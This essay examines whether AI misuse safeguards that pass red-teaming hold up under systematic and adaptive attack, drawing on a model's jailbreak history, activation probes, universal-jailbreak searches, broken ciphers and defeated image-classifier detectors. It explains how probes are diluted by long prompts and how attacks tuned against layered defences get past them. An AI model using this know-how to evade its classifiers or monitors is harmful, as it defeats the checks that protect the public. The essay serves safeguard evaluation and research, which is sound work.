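# Do AI Misuse Safeguards That Pass Red-Teaming Survive Systematic Attack?

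## What misuse safeguards are and how their strength is judged

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops an AI model from helping someone with a harmful task, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers of the most capable models depend on safeguards because anyone with an account could otherwise get the same knowledge that is useful to a microbiologist or a security engineer. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because someone planning serious harm needs many answers.

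Developers usually judge a safeguard by testing it against attacks. They employ a red team (testers who try to get past the safeguard), offer to pay outsiders for any jailbreak they report (a bug bounty), and replay attacks that worked on earlier models. If none of these attacks succeed, developers take that as a sign that the safeguard is strong.

Claude Fable 5, a model that the company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how hard that sign is to interpret. Anthropic put the model behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch the conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. At launch, the company said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing and that outside red teams had found none either, ITPro reported. A hacker soon claimed a jailbreak, but Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's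 *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On 12 June, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes this as a minor break because every weaker model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. On 30 June, it still knew of no universal jailbreak.

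The 1,000 hours showed only that a particular group of people, with particular skills and tricks, had not found a universal jailbreak by the time they stopped. The Amazon finding doesn't contradict that, since it was narrow. But the result gave no reason to think that no universal jailbreak existed, and Anthropic itself says full robustness is probably impossible. Nor did it show how much time or money a more patient or better-funded searcher would need.

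### The layers and what each one sees

A deployed model rarely has only one safeguard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse, but it has no access to the user's earlier conversations. It is also the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

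An input classifier checks each request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the request and the answer together, so it can catch a disguised question whose answer is plainly dangerous. Both have trouble catching a question that is harmful only as part of a larger plan.

Activation probes look somewhere else. As a model processes text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version. If x_j is the activation vector of token j, w a vector of learned weights and n the number of tokens, then

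score = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j

and the probe flags the request when the score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a chosen threshold. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Their best probes matched prompted language models as detectors of cyber misuse at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work fed into the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

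Averaging also has a weakness, which is that a long enough prompt dilutes the tokens that signal misuse. Ten such tokens in a prompt of 10,000 carry only a thousandth of the weight in the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window instead of the average over the whole text. These probes helped with long prompts but, as the researchers acknowledge, did little against attackers who tuned their prompts to the defence.

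Probes and classifiers work well together because they tend to fail on different inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both. If the misses coincide, the second layer adds nothing. This calculation applies to a fixed pool of requests, not to an attacker searching for one input that gets past both layers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore describes testing controls individually, to find the weak component, and together, to see how the whole system behaves.

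Account monitoring is the only layer that tracks a user's behavior across requests. It can detect a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces, as well as the repeated blocked attempts that a search for a jailbreak tends to produce. VKTR reported that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 partly to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several requests. In the safeguards Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the police, while identity checks make it hard to return under another name. The developer also buys newly found jailbreaks and retrains the model and classifiers on them every 24 hours. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, calls these last two measures maintenance safeguards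 and distinguishes them from safeguards that keep people away from the system and those that act inside it.

Every classifier and probe has a threshold that somebody has to choose. Lowering it catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent users (false positives). *Constitutional Classifiers++* accounts for this by comparing systems only after setting each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. At that rate, if 20 of a million conversations were harmful and a classifier caught 19 of them, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be false. This is a good reason to ban people for a pattern of flags rather than a single one. A claim about a safeguard's strength is close to worthless without a false-positive rate, because a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything.

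Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably fine, and calls these requests the safety margin. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests within this margin gives the attacker little of value. Anthropic interprets the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June this way.

### The attacker's knowledge, access and budget

The strength of a safeguard depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what that attacker knows, can access and can spend. Clymer and colleagues write theirs for a "novice", a person with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. If red-teaming suggests that a safeguard would stop this novice, that is very little evidence that it would stop an intelligence service.

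How well a safeguard holds up depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which indicate how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. Black-box attackers can only send inputs. Some get back the probabilities the model assigned to each possible token, while others see only the finished text, which is roughly the position of an ordinary customer. When a developer publishes a model's parameters (an open-weight model), everyone gets white-box access and can also retrain the model to stop refusing. The classifiers on the developer's own servers don't protect copies running elsewhere.

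Judging a safeguard's strength also requires an assumption about how much the attacker knows. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to AI: an evaluation should assume that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence doesn't appear strong only because its tester lacked either. The principle doesn't transfer perfectly, because a cipher's secrecy rests in a key that its users can quickly replace. A classifier has no key, so if an attacker learns exactly where it fails, the developer has to retrain it. But this seems to me a reason to take the principle more seriously, since a defence that works only while nobody understands it can fail for everyone at once.

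A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks that testers reuse whatever the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence, so it can exploit knowledge of how that defence works. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, they broke most of them over 90% of the time, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

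These percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. Even if an attack works on only 1% of attempts, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Averages over many attacks can be more misleading still. A mean success rate of 1% across a thousand attacks could mean that all of them work occasionally, or that ten work every time and the rest never do, in which case an attacker needs only one of those ten.

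Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak also differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. Clymer and colleagues require a method that turns any question into one the model answers as it would without safeguards. A model could therefore have several universal jailbreaks under the first definition but none under the second.

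### Three claims about strength

People who call a safeguard strong may be making a claim about quite different sets of attacks.

In a heuristic evaluation, the claim is that none of the attacks the testers tried worked. The 1,000 hours of bug bounty on Fable 5 are an example. The method benefits from human ingenuity, and Nasr and colleagues note that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. But nobody knows what share of the possible attacks the testers covered. They stop when the money or the ideas run out, and a real attacker may have more of both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) tries to compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, and acknowledges that more research is needed to get from "hard to access" to a statement about overall risk.

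Clymer and colleagues make the heuristic more informative by recording time. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests, and a curve shows how many have been answered after each hour of effort. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's). The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks.

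Systematic search defines a space of attacks, then explores it using a stated procedure and budget. Timm and colleagues, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which have more than 10^8 valid combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 from an expert-guided search. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any in Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

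Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is better evidence than "nobody managed it" because it supports a calculation. If the combinations were drawn uniformly from the space, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the space are universal jailbreaks. But the space has 10^8 combinations, so it could still contain up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and there may be more outside it. The result also depends on how the combinations are chosen. When experts chose them, the count for Grok rose from 63 to 385 with half as many tries.

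The search was systematic but not adaptive, because the space also excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that finding nothing "is not a certificate of safety". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in which the search had found nothing.

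A formal guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no attack in a precisely defined set can succeed, including attacks in the set that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers typically define the set by computing power, for example as all attackers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. For a language model, the set might be all the ways of changing up to three characters of a harmful request. That proof would not cover a user who rephrased the request.

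### Whether a break exists, what it costs and how long it lasts

A safeguard's durability is how much time, effort or money it takes to break it in a reusable way, which is different from whether a break exists at all. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the model to disregard them. The proof doesn't include a method for finding that prompt.

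A system can be secure in practice even if there is a known way to break it. Any cipher with a 128-bit key can be broken by guessing the key, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a machine testing a trillion of them a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The effort that the best known attack requires is called the system's work factor, and a cipher is secure in practice when its work factor is extremely large. Vassilev has a similar practical aim, which is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. Nasr and colleagues warn against taking the comparison too far, because a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can defeat in 24 hours is nowhere near as hard to break as a cipher. A work factor can also fall suddenly if someone publishes a better attack, since it is based only on the best *known* one.

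The measured effort needed to break AI safeguards is small so far. In a talk, Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute said his team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another, with the two released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time a rough metric. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, and the 10 minutes doesn't include the work other people had done earlier.

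How long a jailbreak keeps working depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs it. Anthropic announced its repair of the Amazon technique 18 days after the export controls, and the model was offline for everybody in between. Attempts to grade jailbreaks mostly leave out how long they keep working. Anthropic proposes scoring them on how much capability they unlock, how broadly they unlock it, how easily an attacker can turn them into a working attack, and how easily they can be discovered. Its proposal allows a higher grade when the repair is slow, but doesn't require one. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum's draft has much the same four components.

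An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can diverge. Safeguard A takes 400 hours to break, but the developer takes 100 days to close each break. Safeguard B takes only 5 hours to break, and the developer closes each break within a day. Safeguard C is proven to withstand all small changes of spelling, but an attacker can break it in an hour by rephrasing a request, and the developer takes 30 days to close the break. The example assumes that each new break takes as many hours as the last and that the attacker always has the next one ready before the current one is closed.

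| Safeguard | Does a break exist? | Hours to find one | Days it works | Hours for 30 days of access | Hours for a year of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 400 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| B | Yes | 5 | 1 | 150 | 1,825 |
| C | Not in the certified set; yes outside it | 1 | 30 | 1 | 13 |

C is by far the worst, although it is the only one with a proof. A red team with 100 hours would probably pass A and fail B, and A is in fact the harder target for a month-long project. For a year-long project, B is slightly harder. B's advantage grows if attackers share what they find, because one person's 400 hours of work against A would let everyone else get past it for 100 days without doing any work. The least certain assumption is that each new break takes the same time. If B's daily repairs block only the exact wording of the last attack, the next break might take ten minutes instead of five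 hours, and the 1,825 hours in the table would fall to about 66.

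## Ciphers and signature schemes that passed review and were later broken

For about fifty years, cryptographers have judged schemes by publishing them and letting other experts try to break them. If a scheme survives long enough, banks and governments start to use it. Cryptography therefore has a long record of what happened to schemes after experts had failed to break them, a record that AI safeguards mostly lack.

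### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key cryptosystems, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Their system relies on the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving every case would also lead to fast solutions for many other problems that have resisted researchers for decades.

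Some knapsacks are easy, though. If each number is larger than the sum of all the numbers before it, you can start with the largest, take it if it fits, and work down. Merkle and Hellman started from an easy list and disguised it. The owner multiplies each number by a secret multiplier, divides by a secret modulus and publishes the remainders.

In a small example, the secret list is 2, 3, 6, 13, 27, 52, the modulus is 105 and the multiplier is 31. The first number becomes 2 × 31 = 62. The third becomes 6 × 31 = 186, which leaves 81 after subtracting 105. The public list is 62, 93, 81, 88, 102, 37, and it no longer looks easy. To send the bits 101101, someone adds the first, third, fourth and sixth public numbers and transmits the sum, 268.

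The owner undoes the disguise by multiplying by 61, because 31 × 61 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 105. The total 268 becomes 73, the remainder when 268 × 61 is divided by 105. Then 52 fits into 73 and leaves 21, 27 doesn't fit, 13 leaves 8, 6 leaves 2, 3 doesn't fit, and 2 leaves nothing, which gives back 101101.

An eavesdropper has only the public list and the total. With six numbers there are 64 subsets to try, but with 100 numbers the best general method takes on the order of 2^50 steps, according to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. The system could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival. Experts distrusted the system from the beginning, but for four years nobody found an attack on the basic scheme.

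Adi Shamir announced an attack in April 1982. It exploits a trace the disguise leaves in the public numbers. Multiplying any public number a by 61 gives some multiple k of 105 plus a small secret number, so k/a is always close to 61/105, or 0.5810. For the first three numbers in the example, the fractions are 36/62, 54/93 and 47/81, or 0.5806, 0.5806 and 0.5802. In a full-sized key, the numbers are so long that such close agreement almost never happens by chance. The agreement therefore usually determines the values of k, and Shamir showed how to find them in polynomial time (the work grows only as a fixed power of the key length).

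The attacker doesn't need the owner's secret numbers, because any multiplier and modulus whose ratio is close enough to the original will work. In the example, multiplier 79 and modulus 136 turn the public list into 2, 3, 7, 16, 34, 67, which is also an easy list and decrypts 268 correctly. Odlyzko points out that infinitely many such pairs exist. Brickell's *Solving Low Density Knapsacks* describes a "flurry of activity" after Shamir's announcement, as researchers extended the attack to the other knapsack schemes.

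### Lattice reduction as a general attack

Shamir's attack depended on how Merkle and Hellman had disguised their list. Lagarias and Odlyzko, in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems*, found a general attack, one that doesn't assume any hidden structure. What matters is the density of the knapsack, which is

density = n / log₂(largest public number)

where n is how many numbers the list contains. For the example, this is 6 / log₂ 102 = 6 / 6.67, or about 0.90.

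The attack turns the knapsack into a problem about a lattice, the grid of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole copies of some starting vectors. For each public number, the attacker writes a vector with a 1 in that number's position, the negative of the number at the end, and zeros elsewhere. One more vector has the total at the end and zeros elsewhere. Adding this vector to the vectors for the numbers whose message bits are 1 cancels the last entry and leaves the message bits followed by a zero. In the example, the result is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0), which has length 2. Apart from zero and its own negative, every other vector in the lattice is longer.

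Anyone who can find the shortest vector can read the message. Low density helps the attacker because large public numbers make most other vectors long. Lattice reduction, an algorithm due to László Lovász, looks for short vectors and usually does much better than its proven worst case.

LaMacchia (1993), who worked on a later improvement, puts the limit of the first attacks at a density of 0.6463 and that of the improved one at 0.9408. The example falls between these limits, but they describe large random knapsacks and don't mean much for six numbers. They matter more for Merkle and Hellman's real system, which used a list of 100 numbers of about 200 bits each. Its density was about 0.5, below both limits. To protect against another kind of attack, Merkle and Hellman had also proposed repeating the disguise several times, but each repetition needs a larger modulus, which lowers the density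 further and makes these low-density attacks easier.

NP-completeness did not prevent either attack, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a cryptosystem uses only the cases its key generator produces.

### FEAL and DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambles a 64-bit block of text in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. It then passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes.

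Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published a general attack on ciphers of this type. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference through the rounds instead of the messages themselves. This works because the key K drops out of the difference:

(X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X* ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X*

Only the S-boxes make the next difference uncertain, and they make some output differences more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, a quarter of all pairs give the same output difference, compared with a sixteenth if the spread were even. The attacker chains likely differences together across the rounds and looks for pairs that follow the whole chain, because those pairs reveal bits of the key.

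The designers of FEAL, a fast cipher from the Japanese company NTT, described it as better than DES in several respects. Bert den Boer broke the first version, which had four rounds, using between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages, and Sean Murphy reduced this to 20 in *The Cryptanalysis of FEAL-4 with 20 Chosen Plaintexts*. The designers doubled the rounds to eight, but Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, recovered that version's key in under two minutes on a personal computer, using 2,000 chosen messages.

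The designers then offered FEAL-N, which let users choose the number of rounds, and FEAL-NX, which also had a longer key. Biham and Shamir had found a pattern of differences that persists through each extra round with probability 1/4, so their attack was faster than trying every key for up to 31 rounds. The longer key made no difference because the attack recovers the keys for the individual rounds and doesn't depend on how the cipher generates them.

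DES did much better. The best pattern against it holds for two rounds with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. The attack needs the pattern to hold over 12 of the 16 rounds, which has probability (35/8192)^6, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. It therefore takes roughly 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, all encrypted by a machine that contains the secret key.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that he and the other IBM designers had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. For instance, they required that no more than 8 of the 32 pairs with a given input difference produce the same output difference. After talks with the National Security Agency, they kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have disclosed the attack. Biham and Shamir showed that DES with random S-boxes is very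 easy to break, and that even putting the original S-boxes in a particular different order reduces the work of breaking it to about 2^46 steps.

Outside experts had examined DES for 13 years without learning why it was strong, and Coppersmith says many of them suspected that the secrecy concealed a trap door. The designers had a much better reason for confidence than outside review, because they had tested the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general attack. But their testing covered only the attacks they knew. Mitsuru Matsui later found linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than differential cryptanalysis and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. One of IBM's design criteria happened to help against the new attack, but Coppersmith recalls that the list lacked a stronger criterion they should have used.

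Trying every key was a more practical way to break DES than either attack. The key has only 56 bits, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had estimated that a $20 million machine could test all the possibilities in about a day.

### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition, with several rounds, for encryption and signature schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers. A signature scheme lets a reader check who wrote a message. In 2022, researchers broke two schemes that had reached the competition's late rounds.

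| | Rainbow | SIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Signatures | Agreeing on a secret key |
| Year of the original design | 2005 | 2011 |
| Stage in the competition | One of three signature finalists | Fourth round |
| Time to break the smallest version | 53 hours on a laptop, on average | About an hour on one processor core |
| Mathematics behind the break | Linear algebra and an equation-solving method from 2000 | A theorem from 1997 |

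Rainbow hides a secret set of vectors inside a system of quadratic equations. Researchers attacked it and its predecessors heavily in the early 2000s, and Beullens writes in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that the cryptanalysis seemed to have stabilised after 2008. NIST's competition led researchers to attack Rainbow again. They improved two old attacks during the second round, and Rainbow's designers raised the parameters slightly. Beullens then found new attacks that made the smallest version about a million times easier to break, but the designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements.

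His final attack is simple. He guesses a vector at random, and a good guess reduces the problem to a much smaller system of equations. About one guess in 15 is good and each takes three and a half hours to test, so the attack takes about 53 hours on average. For the smallest second-round version, the estimated work fell from 2^123 elementary operations to 2^61. The slightly larger final-round parameters would take about 256 times as long to break, or a year and a half on the same laptop, which is still far too weak for a scheme meant to withstand governments.

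SIKE's secret is a map (an isogeny) between two elliptic curves. Finding such a map from the two curves alone seems very hard. But for two people to get the same key, each also has to publish where their secret map sends certain points. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used those published points and a theorem by Ernst Kani to reconstruct the secret. Their attack appeared less than four weeks after NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

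Larger keys barely protected SIKE against the Castryck-Decru attack. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, put the time to break the largest version at about 20 hours, and other researchers soon reduced it to 11 seconds.

There had been some warnings before SIKE was broken. In slides on the attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) list earlier attacks on unusual choices of parameters and on a version of the protocol that reused keys. Those attacks did not break SIKE itself, and in 2021 a researcher still published a paper called *The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem*. After the break, the mathematician Steven Galbraith said that it had been natural to worry about undiscovered attacks and that the people who worried had turned out to be right (quoted in StatNano, 2022).

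The decade of work still had value, because the problem of finding a route without the extra points remained hard. But according to the security company Keyfactor (2026), a July 2026 preprint claims a faster algorithm for that problem, which would reduce the safety margin of SQIsign, a signature scheme still in NIST's process.

### How often the submissions failed

Two dramatic breaks are weak evidence of how often review fails. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) examined what had happened to all 69 submissions that NIST accepted for the first round in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. If it was unclear how much computation an attack required, he counted the submission as unbroken.

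By late 2023, researchers had broken 33 of the 69 schemes (48%), including 21 during the first round. Of the 48 that survived that round, they later broke 12 (25%). The 25% is the most useful base rate here because it measures how often a scheme that had survived a little over a year of open attack by specialists was broken in the next five years.

Oddly, the schemes NIST chose fared worse than the ones it dropped. NIST took 28 of the 48 survivors into the second round, and researchers later broke 10 of them, or 36%. By Bernstein's lists, they broke only 2 of the 20 that NIST dropped. NIST's experts may have favoured fast, compact schemes with thinner safety margins. But it's at least as likely that cryptanalysts lost interest in schemes that were out of the competition, in which case some of the 18 rejects listed as unbroken have survived only because nobody is trying to break them.

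These percentages include schemes that no criminal could break in practice. Some attacks took seconds, but Bernstein estimates that breaking EMBLEM, one of the submissions, would take 2^121 operations, which nobody can carry out. On the other hand, his rule for unclear cases and his reliance on published attacks both lower the count. He also left out software errors. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), he argues that breaches often come from software faults that don't show in the specification, and recommends adding post-quantum encryption on top of the older elliptic-curve kind instead of replacing it, so that an attacker has to break both.

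### What a security reduction proves

Cryptographers can use a security reduction, which is a stricter test than waiting for attacks. It is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some other problem with little more effort. If that problem is hard, the scheme is secure against every attack of the kind the proof covers. This guarantee is weaker than the one a certificate gives for a machine-learning model, which doesn't depend on any problem being hard.

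For a method of encrypting long messages with a block cipher (a cipher that, like DES, works on short fixed-size blocks), the result typically looks something like this:

chance of breaking the method ≤ chance of breaking the cipher + c · σ² / 2^128

Here σ is the number of blocks the attacker sees and c is a small constant. After 2^40 blocks, or about 17 million megabytes, the second term is only about 1 in 10^14. The bound does not measure how secure the cipher itself is.

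OCB2, an encryption method proposed in 2004 that also detects tampering, came with a proof of this kind. It became part of an international standard in 2009, and cryptographers widely trusted it because of the proof. Then *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption. Within weeks, *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (Iwata, 2018) extended the attack to decrypt messages.

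OCB2's underlying block cipher was fine. OCB2 masks each block with a secret value, in some places both before and after encryption and in others only before. This masking had been correctly proven secure, as long as the surrounding method follows certain rules about mixing the two forms. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) found that OCB2 doesn't always follow those rules. The proof for the whole method had assumed that it did, and nobody noticed for 14 years. A similar but smaller problem affects its successor, OCB3. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* traces a possible loss of security to an unstated condition in the proof (a nonce is a number that should never repeat under the same key).

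A proof can therefore fail because it contains a mistake, because the supposedly hard problem is easy, or because a real attacker can do something that the proof left out. But a proof also gives reviewers specific steps to check, which they don't have when a scheme has only survived attacks. The mistake in OCB2's proof was in a particular step, and the attacks didn't carry over to the other versions of OCB.

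It is still an open question whether schemes with security proofs last longer than schemes without them. Bernstein notes that supporters of proofs offer anecdotes, while a survey of "provably secure" systems that failed gives no failure rate for systems without proofs. So even cryptography's extensive record doesn't show that a formal guarantee predicts survival better than withstanding expert attack does.

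### How far this applies to AI safeguards

Ciphers and AI safeguards are most alike in how attackers work. Attackers adapt to the target, can often learn its design (under Kerckhoffs's principle, evaluators should assume that they will), and reuse any method that works on a whole family of schemes. Reviewers of AI safeguards usually have less access than the people who attacked SIKE did. A cryptanalyst can download a submission's full design and attack it for years, while someone testing a commercial AI model often sees only its answers and may lose their account for trying to break it. A year without a reported break is therefore weaker evidence of security for an AI safeguard than it was for a NIST submission, and a quarter of the NIST submissions that survived the first round were later broken.

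The comparison is weaker here because a break is harder to define for AI safeguards than for cryptography. NIST set a numerical target, and anyone can check whether a forged signature is valid. No such test exists for whether an answer is harmful. Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether someone had jailbroken Fable 5, but nobody could dispute that Castryck and Decru had recovered SIKE keys. A security reduction is also impossible without a precise definition of harm.

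AI safeguards also lack a secret key. The owner of a knapsack cipher can read messages that an eavesdropper can't, because the owner knows the multiplier and modulus. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question, and a filter given only the question has to treat them alike. Cryptography depends on attackers needing enormously more effort than users, and that gap is much harder to create for AI safeguards.

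AI developers can repair a safeguard after release, at least while the model runs on their own servers, and this is a big advantage. Cryptographers can replace a broken cipher too, but anyone who recorded the old messages can still read them. Repairing an AI safeguard doesn't take back the answers it already let through, but it stops the same method from producing more.

The value of a repair depends on how specific the attack was. FEAL's designers repaired their cipher repeatedly, but the same differential method kept working because they changed the number of rounds and the key length without removing the underlying weakness. A developer who retrains a classifier on a reported jailbreak could easily make the same mistake, so a useful test of the repair would try many variations of the attack, not just the reported prompt.

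## Image-classifier defences re-tested with adaptive attacks

Between 2017 and 2020, many machine-learning groups published image-classifier defences that had withstood every attack they tried. A few other researchers then re-tested those defences with attacks built for each one. Nearly all the new ideas failed, often within a year or two of publication, though one approach, adversarial training, held up. Cryptographers had gone through much the same process with ciphers, but more slowly.

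### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For instance, a person still sees a truck in the altered picture, but the classifier labels it a frog. Much of the research on these examples used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that small are practically invisible. Researchers report a defence's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

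The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image, or at a random point close to it, and repeats one update:

x_new = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here x is the current image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves up or down by the same small step α. Proj then limits how far each value can move in total from where it started. With a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.031, a value that starts at 0.500 might go to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, then stop at 0.531 on the fourth step.

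These tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Suppose a classifier's score were a weighted sum of these values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 0.031 in the worst direction would change the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by less than 0.02.

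PGD is a general attack, like lattice reduction against knapsack ciphers. It works on any classifier with a usable gradient, whatever the defence's design, and adapting it often means rewriting only the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Against image defences, this algorithm needs little compute and did far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in computer security, where the best attacks mostly come from human ingenuity. Language models are harder to search this way, because an attacker can't change a word by 0.01, and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably.

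### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, many researchers had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect them, much as a classifier safeguard flags harmful requests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject.

Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who doesn't know a detector is present but uses a stronger attack than most of the designers had used. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed. One of the six reads the classifier's inner layers, as activation probes do in language models. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the stronger attacks and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

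They then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector and wrote loss functions for both fooling the classifier and getting past the detector. All ten detectors failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Keeping the detector's exact parameters secret hardly helped. Against one detector, an attacker who trained a copy on different images succeeded 98% of the time.

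The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that it had survived an adaptive attack. Instead they changed the attack's loss function so that many randomised copies of the classifier had to make the same mistake, and the new attack worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as usual, but they were still too small to see.

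*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several detectors that seemed to work well together, and found that the combinations were not much harder to beat than the individual detectors. Layered AI safeguards could fail in the same way against an attacker who optimises against every layer at once.

### Gradient masking and the ICLR 2018 defences

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a useful gradient to find adversarial examples. A designer can therefore pass a PGD test by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes in the image, or just by breaking the gradient. The second method, called gradient masking, does not remove the adversarial examples.

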